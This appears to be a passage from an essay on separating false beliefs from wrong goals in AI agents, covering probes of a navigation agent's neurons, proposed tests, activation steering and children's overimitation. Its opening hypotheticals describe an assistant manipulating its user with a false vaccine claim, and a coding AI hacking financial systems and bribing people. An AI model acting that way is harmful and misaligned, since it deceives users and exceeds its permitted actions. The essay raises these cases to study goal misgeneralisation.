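Shah and colleagues continue their story about Alice's scheduling assistant during the pandemic. The assistant offers to book a restaurant, and Alice asks for a video call instead. An assistant that was only mistaken about her wishes would now arrange the call, but this one tells her that she would enjoy the restaurant more. When she says she doesn't want to get sick, it assures her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she gives in.

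They intend this as an example of a wrong goal, and they stipulate that the assistant knows what Alice prefers. The conversation alone doesn't establish that, because an assistant that wanted the best for Alice but had false beliefs about vaccines and about what she enjoys could have said the same things. Correcting those beliefs would fix that assistant but not the one they describe, which might look for another way to persuade her.

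Greater ability should often correct a false belief, but it can make a wrong goal more harmful. In another of their hypothetical examples, an AI that writes code has the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its submissions. At first, its best method is to write useful code. After it learns more about the world from the Internet, it hacks into financial systems and bribes people to click.

If a network has no separate beliefs and goals, neither expectation is reliable. "Imitate demonstration" would then only summarise what the agent did with an anti-expert, and might not predict what it does with two partners who disagree, or with one who stops moving. Designers would have to test each new kind of situation, because no single goal would connect the agent's behaviour across them.

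## Experiments that could separate belief from goal

To tell a false belief from a wrong goal, researchers can examine the agent's network or put the agent in situations where the two would lead to different behaviour. The navigation agent's developers have examined its network and found two kinds of neuron whose activity is easy to interpret.

### Neurons that track the partner

At each step, the agent's memory outputs 512 numbers, one per neuron. To find out which neurons carry information about the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran the trained agent for 200 episodes in which the expert vanished at a random time. At every step, they recorded the memory's output and whether the expert was visible. They then trained a probe (a small classifier) on 70% of the recordings to predict from the memory whether the expert was visible, and tested it on the rest. A few "social neurons" received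 over 90% of the probe's total weight, and their activity changed sharply when the expert vanished.

The researchers then replaced the recorded activity of the social neurons with random values and, separately, did the same for all the other neurons. The probe could reliably predict whether the expert was there from the social neurons alone.

Both interventions changed the probe's test data and left the running agent unchanged, so they show which neurons the probe relies on but not whether the agent uses those neurons to decide where to go. A better test would hold the agent's social neurons at their "partner absent" values while an anti-expert is visible, and check whether the agent still follows it.

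Even if it did, that would not show that the agent's goal is to follow. An agent whose only goal is points also has to detect whether its partner is there, because it should use the expert's route when it can see the expert and its own memory when it can't. The attention loss is also a more ordinary explanation for the neurons, since it trained the network to track its partner's position. When the developers trained an agent without that loss, the probe performed poorly and found no social neurons.

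### The neuron that fires inside a sphere

The developers call the spheres "goals", so their "goal neuron" is a neuron that responds to spheres. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the neuron becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active while the agent is inside. Its activity dips slightly just before the agent leaves, then falls to around zero. This happens whether or not the agent is following anyone. The neuron also fired both times when the agent entered the same sphere twice and only the first entry was rewarded, so its activity doesn't depend on earning a point.

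This neuron therefore does not encode following. The developers suggest that it anticipates reward. Penalties did not weaken its response when a noisy expert was present, so if the developers are right, the agent still expected points from its partner's route after being penalised, which fits a false belief. But an imitator could have the same expectation, because following always led to points in training. The neuron may also only register that the agent is inside a sphere, which would be useful to an agent with either goal.

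### Five tests of the navigation agent

The table gives five tests and what each explanation predicts. The false-belief column assumes an agent whose goal is to score points and who can still learn to doubt its partner. An agent that can never doubt its partner will act like an imitator in most of these tests.

| Test | False belief | Wrong goal | No separate beliefs and goals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
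| Read the agent's estimate of future reward just before a penalty | The estimate is high | The estimate may be low while the agent keeps following | The estimate may have little to do with where the agent goes | Proposal |
| Give it cheap, clear evidence that the partner is bad | It leaves | It keeps following | Depends on how closely the evidence resembles training | Proposal |
| Let it see the right order, then make the partner wrong | It returns to the right order, unless it concludes that the order has changed | It keeps following | No firm prediction | Run, in one plotted episode: it kept following |
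| Move the spheres when a wrong partner leaves | It heads for the spheres in their new places | It may walk the old route over empty ground | Either, or a mixture | Proposed by the developers, for another purpose |
| Retrain it briefly with a few bad partners | It soon becomes wary of bad partners in general | It changes slowly, or only with partners like the new ones | It changes only in situations like the new ones | Proposal |

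**The reward estimate.** Researchers could read the network's estimate of future reward as the agent approaches a sphere. They can also calculate roughly what it should be. The estimate discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99387 per step. An expert that enters 24 spheres in 1,800 steps reaches one about every 75 steps, and 0.99387⁷⁵ is about 0.63. Early in an episode, an agent that is about to enter a sphere and expects a point there and at every later sphere should have an estimate of:

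1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

If the agent expects a penalty at every sphere, the estimate should be about −2.7. If it expects one penalty and then points again, the estimate should be −1 + 0.63 × 2.7, or about 0.7.

If the estimate were near −2.7 while the agent kept walking into the sphere, that would be strong evidence against a false belief, because the network would be predicting penalties as the agent headed for them. An estimate near 2.7 would be less informative. Training fits the estimate to the rewards the agent collects, whatever its goal, so an imitator trained only with experts would probably also predict points.

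Penalties alone may not give this agent clear evidence about its partner, and researchers can't warn it because it has no input for instructions. They could instead arrange the spheres so that points lie just off the partner's route. Suppose the rewarded cycle is A, B, C, D, E, and the agent has just received a penalty at A. The anti-expert walks from A to D, passing so close to B that the agent brushes against it. The agent gains a point at B, which its partner skipped, and loses one at D, where its partner led it.

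An agent that left after a few such episodes of gain and loss could not be a pure imitator. One that stayed might be an imitator or might not have understood the evidence. This test can therefore provide evidence against a wrong goal, and the reward estimate can provide evidence against a false belief, so both would be worth running on the same agent.

In the earlier test, the agent kept following a bot that showed the right order for 900 steps and then a wrong one. Hiding the bot for the last 450 steps could make this test more informative. If the agent then went back to the original order, it must have kept that order in memory while following the wrong one, which would be hard to explain by a belief that the order had changed. If it repeated the wrong order, both explanations would remain possible. The agent might believe that the wrong order is now the rewarded one, or its goal might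 be to reproduce the latest demonstration.

Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed moving the spheres to test whether an agent remembers the path or the order. In training, the spheres stayed in place throughout each episode, so an agent could use either kind of memory. If it visits the moved spheres in the demonstrated order, it has remembered the order, but its goal remains unclear. If it walks to a spot where a sphere used to be, its next move can help identify its goal. An agent whose goal is to score points should turn towards a sphere it can see, while one whose goal is to reproduce the path should continue to the next empty spot.

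The developers proposed training with varied experts, but not briefly retraining the finished agent. Their agent went through about 4 million steps, or some 2,200 episodes, an hour. If one partner in ten were an anti-expert, an hour of retraining would include about 220 episodes with one. Researchers should then measure how closely the agent follows its partner, since its score may stay low simply because it can't find the correct order alone.

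The speed of retraining would be weak evidence, because nobody knows how quickly a network of this kind should lose a belief compared with a goal. A better test would pair the retrained agent with a different kind of bad partner, such as the bot that starts out right. But retraining could also give an imitator a new goal, so even a broad improvement would not show that the original fault was a false belief.

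The explanation without separate beliefs and goals is the hardest to test because it makes so few predictions. The best evidence for it would be results that fit neither of the other explanations. For example, an agent might abandon anti-experts in small worlds and follow them in large ones, with no corresponding difference in its reward estimate.

### Changing the inferred task inside a language model

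Researchers can also intervene on the task that a language model has inferred. One method is activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push its output towards some concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats steering as a change to the model's prior, and examples in the prompt as evidence. Put simply:

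log odds of a task = log prior odds + shift from steering + evidence from examples

If this is right, enough examples can cancel the effect of steering. With made-up numbers, if steering lowers the log odds by 3 and each example raises them by 0.5, six examples return them to their original value.

Researchers could use a similar trade-off to study a model that asks "What's 6?". They could steer the model towards asking, then add dialogues in which the computer immediately answers a sum without unknowns. If a few such dialogues offset the steering, the habit behaves like a belief about the task. If even a long series has no effect, a fixed preference for asking becomes more plausible, although a belief held with near-certainty would look the same. The formula describes only the model's outputs, so a good fit would not prove that the model stores beliefs separately from goals.

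Finding the parts of a model that infer the task doesn't show whether the fault is a false belief or a wrong goal either. The attention heads that Gao and Gao identified in 2026 copy labels from matching examples, whether those labels are right or wrong. A model whose goal is to help the user needs such heads to work out what the user wants, but a model whose goal is simply to copy also needs them to find what to copy. The layer-by-layer study of wrong examples has the same limitation.

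### Children who copy useless actions

Psychologists have faced a similar question about children, who often copy actions that visibly contribute nothing to the result, a habit called overimitation. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children aged three to five out of it. The children learned to point out the useless steps when an adult did something like stroking a plastic jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. According to Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007), the training was meant to teach them that the adult was unreliable.

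The children then watched an adult use needless steps on unfamiliar objects, including a box with a toy turtle inside. They could see which steps had an effect, but they copied the useless ones too. They kept doing this even when the researchers told them to copy only the necessary steps.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that watching the adult had distorted the children's beliefs about how the object worked. On this account, warnings and time pressure had little effect because the children already believed the useless steps helped to open the object.

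Shah and colleagues concluded the opposite because the navigation agent persisted despite penalties. Both conclusions depend on an assumption about what the learner would have done if it had understood the evidence.

Kenward and colleagues argued in 2011 that children learn a norm instead, meaning that they think the useless action is something one ought to do. The researchers asked five-year-olds about actions the children had seen. Most did not say that the useless action was necessary for reaching the goal, but most did say this about a comparable action that was necessary. The children could usually explain what the necessary action did, but were unsure what the useless one was for.

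These answers count against the false-belief account, at least in its simplest form. But a child who is unsure what an action is for might still assume that it does something. Kenward and colleagues also found that four-year-olds usually left out the useless action if an adult had already performed it. This fits a norm that somebody should perform the action once, but it fits a false causal belief equally well, because a child who thought the action unlocked the box would see no need to repeat it.

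### Later evidence on why children copy

*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) points out that Kenward and colleagues included only children who overimitated, so they could not compare copiers with non-copiers. The 2014 study made that comparison using familiar objects, whose cause and effect children should easily understand. Still, 62% of the children copied a useless action at least once, and older children copied more. Children who copied an action later rated it as more irrational than non-copiers did.

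This is hard to explain if the children copied because they thought the action worked. But the ratings came after the copying, so some children may have realised an action was silly only once they had done it. The study also used familiar objects, so it can't rule out false beliefs about unfamiliar ones, the kind with which Lyons and colleagues found overimitation.

Experiments can also measure more than copying. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) note that the rival accounts generally make the same predictions about whether children will copy, which is also the difficulty with the navigation agent. Their other predictions differ. If children have learned a norm, they should protest when somebody else leaves out the useless action, and they should both copy and protest less when the setting differs from the original demonstration. Causal accounts don't predict this flexibility. Children did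 copy less in a different setting, and an earlier study by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also supported norms over causal confusion.

Other results are harder to explain by norms or a wish to please. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) found high rates of overimitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. The study suggests that people may copy more or less everything because they assume it is needed. Experiments with tools also provide some evidence of causal confusion. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which making a hook from a pipe-cleaner was useful and circling a bottle with a string was not. Children copied the useless action less than in experiments that used one tool for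 both actions. A tool that works for one action may make the other look useful too.

*Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) cites findings that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do. This suggests that overimitation doesn't come only from a young child's poor grasp of cause and effect, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because adults might also have learned that unexplained steps often matter. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe one account of this kind, in which people first copy everything, assuming it is somehow relevant, and may refine what they do later.

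The evidence doesn't favour one explanation for every case. Causal confusion is more plausible when the mechanism is unfamiliar, and norm-following is more plausible when children recognise an action as silly or object to others leaving it out. Two networks that both follow a bad partner might do so for different reasons, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

### When children become selective

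*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) summarises earlier findings that children choose whom to copy based partly on the person's familiarity, age and trustworthiness. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (2025) also describes children as highly selective, and discusses the view that they copy partly to feel close to the other person or to belong to a group.

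*The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* tested whether a demonstrator's apparent knowledge affects copying in children aged four to seven. Some children saw a person who had been taught how to use a box demonstrate an inefficient method, and an untaught person demonstrate an efficient one. Others saw untaught people demonstrate both methods. Information about teaching increased copying, but only at ages six and seven. Copying also increased when the children could not see how the box worked. Both effects make sense for a learner that relies on others when it lacks information, even though the "knowledgeable" person's method was worse.

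*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports the result most relevant to the navigation agent. Children copied kind and unkind people equally at first, but came to prefer the kind ones once they knew that the task had more than one solution. Selective copying may therefore depend on having an alternative. Similarly, an agent that can't find the order alone gains little from doubting its partner, which is another reason to repeat the anti-expert test with an agent from the fourth phase of training.

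The agent kept following its partner after the partner switched from the right order to a wrong one, even though the agent had an alternative. That looks less selective than the children's behaviour. But an unkind person can still know how to open a box, so the children's preference may have had nothing to do with reliability.

### What networks can and cannot tell us about copying

In *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues connect children's copying with Bayesian inference, and argue that statistical evidence and signs of teaching influence which actions children copy. A useless step may then be reasonable to copy if the adult seems to be teaching it, just as following others is reasonable for an agent that has only met experts.

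Leibo, Köster and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) give a simpler account in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, a published commentary that cites the navigation agent. They argue that, in the right environments, systems that do not deliberate can learn by trial and error both instrumental copying, which aims at a result, and ritual copying, which follows how something is done.

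If they are right, a network's copying could look like a false belief in one setting and like respect for a norm in another, even if the network reasons about neither. That makes it more credible that the navigation agent's behavior can be explained without separate beliefs and goals. It doesn't establish that explanation, because trial and error may have produced something different in this agent's environment.

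The comparison between children and the agent is imperfect because a child who copies a useless step usually still gets the toy, whereas the agent loses points by copying. A partner that visits the spheres in the right order but walks a pointless loop around each one would more closely match what the children see. There is some evidence that children keep copying even when it puts them at a disadvantage, but a small disadvantage is different from a demonstration that defeats the purpose of the task.

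Norms are also harder to attribute to the agent than to children. People correct children as they grow up, and children can protest when others break a rule. In the navigation game, the agent gets rewards and punishments only for which spheres it enters, not for how it moves, and it has no action that would count as a protest. Researchers also can't ask it why it followed.

The distinction between belief and goal means something different for a child. A child who has learned a norm may believe that stroking the jar is part of the task. If the adult only wanted the toy out, the child has inferred the wrong task, and copies the stroking because of a false belief about what the adult wants. As with the film reviews, we can't use a score to decide what counts as a mistake, because the child also has to work out what the adult expects.

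The developers suggest comparing versions of the agent that lack one training ingredient with children of different ages, though they say their method does not directly model how people develop. Such experiments would have a practical advantage over studies of children alone, because researchers can restore exactly the same network before every test, while a child may learn from the first test and behave differently in the next.
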